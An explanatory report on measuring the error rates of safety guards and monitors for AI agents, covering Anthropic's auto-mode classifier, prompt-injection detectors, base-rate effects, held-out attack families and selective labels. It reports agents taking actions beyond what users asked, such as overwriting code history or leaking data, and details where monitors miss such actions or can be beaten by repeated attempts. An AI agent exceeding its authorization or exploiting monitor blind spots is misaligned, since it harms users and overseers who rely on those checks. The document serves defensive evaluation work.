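The instructions tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same input again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

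| | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | False permits, 52 real actions beyond the user's request | False permits, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. If a false permit is 99 times as bad as a false block, the 8.1-point drop in false blocks outweighs the 10.4-point rise in false permits only when harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by more than about 127 to 1. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

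In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the code's history.

A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something safer, so a false block usually requires only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user how to proceed, or ends the process if no user is available.

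The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites its results as a miss rate of up to 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. The fixed rule for file edits lets changes inside a project go unchecked, on the assumption that they are safe because the user can review and undo them later.

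Auto mode did much better on obvious dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who each saw one clearly dangerous command per session among their permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

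Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether the agent is about to upload code to a public or private destination, so it can distinguish a routine upload from a leak. After this and other changes, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

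### What a Markov chain treats as known

The state-merging monitor *ProbGuard*, which first appeared in 2025 as Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The model tracks only whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least ten minutes. Absences of one and nine minutes therefore count as the same state, although the second leaves much less time to return. The model also does not distinguish heating water from heating oil, or a robot that has forgotten the stove twice from one that never has. If the training traces contained only water and short absences, the monitor would still treat the other situations as known.

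The model must also assign a probability to transitions that never occurred in training. For the household tasks, it adds one imaginary occurrence of every transition that the designer considers possible, much like the smoothed estimates in shields. With 30 recorded transitions and four possible next states, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. In the driving tests, the researchers used raw frequencies instead, because their formal guarantee would have required an impractical number of traces with smoothing. The same transition would then get a probability of zero. The guarantee covers errors in the estimated probabilities, but not facts missing from the state description.

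Each model was built from only 30 traces, fewer than the guarantee requires. The monitor intervened when the predicted chance of staying safe fell below a set threshold. On safe driving traces, its false-alarm rate was 0% with a threshold of 30%, 75% with a threshold of 50%, and 100% with a threshold of 70%. The longest advance warning of a violation, 38.7 seconds, came at the 70% threshold.

In the household tasks, stopping the agent whenever its predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe runs from 40.6% to 2.6%, but also reduced completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%. Warning the agent and letting it choose again resulted in 14.1% unsafe runs and 47.7% completed tasks.

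### Asking a person

Some guards can permit an action, block it or refer it to a person, but false-block and false-permit rates cover only the first two outcomes. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined how much this matters by auditing their own system, CASCADE, which checks text for prompt injections (instructions planted to take control of an agent). The table shows CASCADE's decisions on 5,000 requests without its optional language-model reviewer.

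| Requests | Permitted | Referred to a person | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,479 malicious | 182 | 3,269 | 28 |
| 1,521 harmless | 1,343 | 155 | 23 |

If a referral counts as a block, CASCADE blocked 94.77% of malicious requests and 11.70% of harmless ones. If only denials count, it blocked 0.80% of malicious requests and 1.51% of harmless ones. Quoting the 94.77% and 1.51% figures together would overstate CASCADE's performance, because they come from different ways of counting.

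The actual rates depend on the reviewer. If reviewers rejected only 13.6% of the malicious requests they received, as testers did in Anthropic's study, the whole system would stop about 14% of attacks. Published rates are therefore hard to interpret without separate counts of permitted, referred and denied cases, for both harmless and dangerous requests.

CASCADE referred 68.5% of all requests to reviewers, but most of the test requests were malicious. It referred only about 10% of the harmless ones, so reviewers would probably get far fewer referrals from ordinary traffic.

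Rates that treat referrals as blocks can also hide large changes. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş added the language-model reviewer, it turned 1,492 referrals into denials, including 49 of harmless requests. When only denials were counted as blocks, the share of attacks caught rose from 0.80% to 42.28%, and the false-block rate rose from 1.51% to 4.73%. Neither rate changed when referrals were counted as well.

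In the individual records, all 23 harmless requests in the "denied" column were blocked by a component meant to check tools' responses for leaked passwords and similar data. The software mistakenly ran this component on the beginning of each request, so it denied, for example, a question about resetting a forgotten password. The false-block rate of 1.51% therefore does not measure how well CASCADE recognizes prompt injections.

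A guard can also block an action because it fails to give a usable answer. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, a small model had to explain its decision in a fixed format, and the software blocked the action if it couldn't read the answer. The guard blocked all 80 unauthorized actions, but 58 of those blocks were due to unreadable answers. It let through only 10 of the 80 authorized actions. When the software forced the output into the correct format, the guard still blocked every unauthorized action and let through 71 authorized ones.

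The guard's confidence usually determines which cases reach a person. With its calibration term, UniGuard decided 73% to 78% of cases on the three benchmarks by itself, about twice as many as without the term. But its F1 score on the ATBench cases it decided fell from 87.5 to 75.0, probably because these now included harder ones.

Guards can also be confident about cases they judge inconsistently. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a program that classifies tools to apply users' own rules to them. The program referred only 3 of 120 tools to the user. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs, and its confidence in some of those five was still high enough to avoid referral.

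People may not know whether an action is authorized either. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks were authorized, and answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. The person who gave the agent its instructions might find this easier to judge, because they know what they meant.

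## Measuring false permits and false blocks

Test sets such as ATBench contain a far higher share of dangerous cases than ordinary use, where nearly everything a safety model checks is harmless. A model with low error rates on a test set can therefore be wrong almost every time it blocks something in ordinary use. Test error rates can also be too low, because test cases often resemble the training data more closely than future cases will.

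### Rare dangers

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. Its guard blocks 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the safe ones.

| | Blocked | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous actions | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 blocks are correct, or 0.9%. On a test set with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless actions, the same guard would make about 90 correct blocks and one false one, so 99% of its blocks would be correct. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

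share of correct blocks = qc / (qc + (1 − q)f),

where q is the share of actions that are dangerous, c is the share of dangers the guard catches, and f is its false-block rate. When q is small, f matters far more than c. Catching every danger would raise the share of correct blocks only to 1.0%, while reducing the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%.

The guard prevents 90 false permits but causes 9,999 false blocks. It therefore reduces total harm only if a false permit is more than about 111 times as bad as a false block. If a false permit is 99 times as bad, having no guard would do less harm.

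Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log entries and two break-ins a day, each break-in affecting ten entries. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real.

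Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring such a detector. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false, although nobody had yet tested this for intrusion detection. A guard that blocks automatically works even if nobody reads its alarms, but users may switch it off if it stops them too often.

### Errors over a long task

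False blocks add up over a task. If a harmless run has n steps and the guard wrongly blocks each with probability f, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A guard with a false-block rate of 1% per step interrupts about 39% of harmless 50-step runs. To interrupt no more than 5% of them, it needs a rate of about 0.1% per step. At the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode, it would interrupt 18% of harmless runs with 50 checked actions.

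The share of runs that a guard interrupts depends on whether its errors cluster. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks half the steps in the 2% of runs that rely on one tool, and none in other runs. If runs are equally long, its false-block rate per step is 1%, but it interrupts only 2% of runs, fewer than if the same errors were spread across all runs. A test should therefore count interrupted runs as well as blocked steps.

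The chance of a false permit also grows with repeated attempts. If a guard catches 90% of dangerous steps, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 41% chance of getting at least one past it.

### How many trials a test needs

A guard that blocks all 300 dangerous actions in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the test can only rule out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

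If only 100 actions in a million are dangerous, a random sample would need about 3 million actions to include 300 dangerous ones, so testers usually have to create dangerous cases.

Variations of one case don't count as independent trials. Suppose the 300 actions are 30 attacks, each worded ten ways, and the guard always treats different wordings of the same attack alike. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5%.

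*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), a study of attacks on websites, therefore repeated part of its analysis counting all variants of an attack as one unit. It also tested a model called Jev on nine attacks that were published after Jev's release and so were unlikely to be in its training data. Jev caught all nine, but the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate extends down to 66%.

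### Holding out whole families

Developers often test a model on a random share of their examples, so most test cases closely resemble examples in the training data. A stricter test excludes a whole family of situations from training, such as every attack of one type, every prompt from one source or every run of one task. Three recent studies compared the two approaches.

Kisielewicz and colleagues tested fast models that either permit a web request or forward it to a slower system for examination. Each model was allowed to forward 5% of harmless requests, and an attack counted as caught if the model forwarded it. The researchers compared results on the same path-traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside a website's public folder, with and without other path-traversal examples in the training data.

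*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained classifiers on a chatbot's internal activity to detect malicious prompts, and held out one source dataset at a time. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained detectors on records of AI agents' tool calls and held out whole tasks. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a model ranks a random malicious case above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

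| Study | Model or input | Measure | Family in training data | Family held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kisielewicz and colleagues | ModernBERT, a small language model | attacks caught | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| | Laya, another small language model | attacks caught | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| | Model based on short character sequences | attacks caught | 97.3% | 2.1% |
| Fomin | Activity of Llama 3.1 8B | ranking score | 0.996 | 0.912 |
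| | Activity of Qwen 3.5 2B | ranking score | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Zavrak | Tool names and other metadata | ranking score | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| | Contents of tool calls and results | ranking score | 0.992 | 0.891 |

In Zavrak's data, different tasks use different tools. With a random split, a detector can learn which tools belong to which task instead of how to recognize attacks. Holding out tasks removes this shortcut, but others may remain. For example, the harmless sessions came from eight language models, while all the attacks targeted one, so a detector might identify attacks partly by recognizing that model.

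Many of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly by identifying their source. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. However, datasets that contain both kinds of prompt also showed a large gap, and removing 14 suspected shortcut features hardly changed the results. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close it.

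An average over held-out families doesn't predict how a model will handle a new one. Fomin found that, across six datasets, accuracy on the official test split differed by 1 to 25 percentage points from accuracy when the whole dataset was held out. On one set of attacks against agents, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9%, while the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Results can also vary between training runs, which a test of a single run can't reveal. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data without path-traversal examples. The model caught at least 98.4% of familiar attacks in every run, but its detection rate for path-traversal attacks ranged from 50% to 81%.

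The researchers also set a conformal threshold meant to keep each model from permitting more than 5% of attacks. ModernBERT permitted 1.2% of attacks from familiar families but 65% of the held-out path-traversal attacks. The 5% guarantee doesn't cover the path-traversal attacks because they aren't exchangeable with the attacks in the calibration set. If a website received ten million requests a day and one in 1,000 was a path-traversal attack, ModernBERT would permit about 6,500 of those 10,000 attacks.

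Holding out a family of attacks from training doesn't always reduce a detector's performance. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that the AdvGuard detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks when each of four families was held out in turn, with no false blocks. But the researchers split the harmless prompts at random, so the test doesn't show how AdvGuard treats unfamiliar harmless prompts. Each test also had only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false-block rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million harmless prompts.

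Developers often can't tell whether an attack family is new to a pretrained model. Jev caught at least 98% of the attacks in every family that Kisielewicz and colleagues held out, but its undisclosed training data may include those families.

Writing new test cases is one way to avoid this problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

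These two drops have different causes. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. Across both sets combined, Llama Guard 3 permitted 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. At these same rates on each set, its accuracy would still have fallen from 51% to 27%, so the smaller share of harmless prompts explains nearly all of its drop.

Qwen3Guard missed about two thirds of the new harmful prompts but only about a tenth of the public ones, so the mix doesn't explain its drop. Its training data may have included some of the public prompts, but Young notes that the results can't prove this. The new prompts may also have been harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to get past guards.

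### Comparing models fairly

A model can look better than another just because its threshold for blocking is lower. In Fomin's tests, a detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but also blocked 82.4% of harmless ones. A detector from ProtectAI blocked 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught none of the directly harmful requests and only 8% of the instructions planted in other material. Comparing catch rates alone would favour Deepset's detector, even though it blocks too many harmless prompts to be usable.

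A fair comparison holds one error rate constant and measures the other, as in the tests of camera-based filters in the maze. For rare dangers, the false-block rate is often easier to hold constant, because harmless test cases are plentiful. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a strict version that uses one threshold with a low false-block rate for all datasets, removes duplicates across datasets and holds out whole datasets.

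The choice of error rate also affects the result. When Kisielewicz and colleagues let models send on 5% of harmless requests, a model called Clef caught 98% of path-traversal attacks, but it caught only 68% when the limit was 0.1%. Developers should therefore compare models at the error rate they can accept.

A model can have a high overall catch rate and still miss many attacks from one family. ModernBERT's catch rate averaged about 90% over the seven held-out attack families, but it was 56% for path traversal and 100% for two others. False blocks can also be concentrated on particular websites. Of the 21 websites with the largest number of harmless test requests, Jev sent on no requests from 11, but it sent on 88% of those from one website whose software added a stray pair of braces.

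A test with only dangerous cases can make a model look better than it is. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT on older attacks generated by a security scanner, and it caught 99% of 423 recent ones. But it also flagged 89% of the harmless copies they made of some attacks by replacing only the malicious value. A model that couldn't read the values caught 93% of the recent attacks and flagged every harmless copy. Both models had apparently learned what scanner-generated requests look like.

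### Actions without outcomes

An accident may reveal that a safety model wrongly permitted a dangerous action, but when the model wrongly blocks a harmless action, there is no outcome to reveal the mistake because the action never happens. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Retraining on such records can't correct a false block, because they contain no outcomes for blocked actions. Shields can have self-confirming blocks for the same reason.

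People who review only the blocks can't find the false permits. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links selective labels to verification bias in medicine, which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease. In the example with a million actions, reviewers who checked every block would find all 9,999 false blocks but none of the 10 false permits, and might conclude that the guard catches every danger.

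Missing outcomes also limit what developers can learn by running a new model on an old log. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. If a new model would refuse a loan that the lender granted, developers can check the records to see whether the borrower repaid, but if it would grant a loan that the lender refused, there is no repayment record to check.

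Suppose a new guard would permit 30 actions that the old one blocked, and the penalty is 99 for a false permit and 1 for a false block. Each of these actions adds 99 to the total penalty if it is dangerous and subtracts 1 if it is harmless. Permitting all 30 could therefore lower the total by as much as 30 or raise it by as much as 2,970, and the log has no information that would narrow this range.

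A randomized trial can show the difference in false blocks between two guards in use. Suppose each guard receives 1,000 randomly assigned actions. Guard A permits 900 that turn out to be harmless, and Guard B permits 940. Both received about the same number of harmless actions, so B must have made about 40 fewer false blocks, although nobody knows what any blocked action would have done. The trial doesn't show how many false blocks either guard made in total.

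As D'Amour explains, this reasoning assumes that a decision about one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. Blocked agents often try something else, so testers would need to assign whole runs, rather than single actions, to each guard.

Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences in leniency between existing decision-makers. Their method, contraction, starts with defendants whose outcomes are known because a lenient judge released them. The algorithm removes the riskiest defendants until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers then compare the rate at which the remaining defendants failed to appear in court with the rate for defendants the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the judges received similar cases.

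Audits can supply some of the missing labels. In a random sample of 300 blocks from the million actions, about 297 would be false, so even a small audit would show that most blocks are false. Audits are much less useful for finding false permits, because only about one in 99,000 permitted actions is dangerous. Testers can instead plant known dangers among ordinary requests, as Anthropic did when it compared auto mode with human testers.

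The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulator experiments that replay the same scenario with and without a safety monitor. Researchers can then count both the accidents the monitor prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily, but these counts are only as accurate as the simulator's representation of the real world.

A developer can also permit a random share of the blocked actions that couldn't cause serious harm. Suppose the model flags 4,000 such low-risk actions and the developer permits 5% of them, or 200. If 196 prove harmless, about 3,920 of the 4,000 flags (20 × 196) were probably wrong. This estimate doesn't cover high-risk actions, which the developer can't safely permit. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a related approach to screening job applicants, where employers learn how good applicants are only if they interview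 them.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Error rates don't show what happens after a block. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system:

- **Safety gain** is the harm without the monitor minus the harm with it.
- **Residual hazard** is the harm that remains with the monitor, compared with a system that makes no errors.
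- **Availability cost** is the useful work lost because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 actions, and every dangerous action it permits causes one unit of harm. The last two columns show the harm if the system's response to a block is always safe, and if that response causes one unit of harm 10% of the time.

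| Actions | Number | Harm without monitor | Harm with safe fallback | Harm with risky fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, blocked | 80 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Dangerous, permitted | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless, blocked | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Harmless, permitted | 850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 33 |

With the safe fallback, the safety gain is (100 − 20)/1,000, or 0.08, and the residual hazard is 0.02. If each harmless action is worth one unit of work, the availability cost is 50/1,000, or 0.05. With the risky fallback, the safety gain falls to 0.067 and the residual hazard rises to 0.033, although the monitor makes the same decisions.

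Guerin and colleagues tested a safety monitor on a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian while faults such as smoke or sun glare affected its camera images. When they counted only whether the monitor caught the pedestrian detector's errors, the safety gain was 0.187 and the availability cost was 0.065. When they counted accidents and driving time, the safety gain was 0.075 and the availability cost was 0.8. The monitor prevented only half of the accidents, and a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Without the monitor, the car had only about eight accidents in 53 runs, so the share the monitor prevented is very uncertain.

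*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies the same measures to its aircraft landing system. Three kinds of monitor together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3.

In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that had to make an emergency landing in a city. Its monitor rejected landing sites that appeared to contain roads or buildings. If no site was left, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by how many unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would actually land, because rejecting a good site could leave the drone with a worse one.

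The table also gives a simple condition for when a monitor improves safety. If a fallback causes one unit of harm with probability r, the monitor prevents one unit for every correct block but adds r for every block, correct or not. It therefore improves safety only if

r < correct blocks / all blocks.

In the table, 80 of 130 blocks are correct, so even a fallback that causes harm half the time would leave the system safer than it would be without the guard. In the example with a million actions, only 0.9% of blocks are correct. If stopping the agent causes equally serious harm more than 0.9% of the time, the guard makes the system more dangerous, even though it blocks 90% of dangerous actions.
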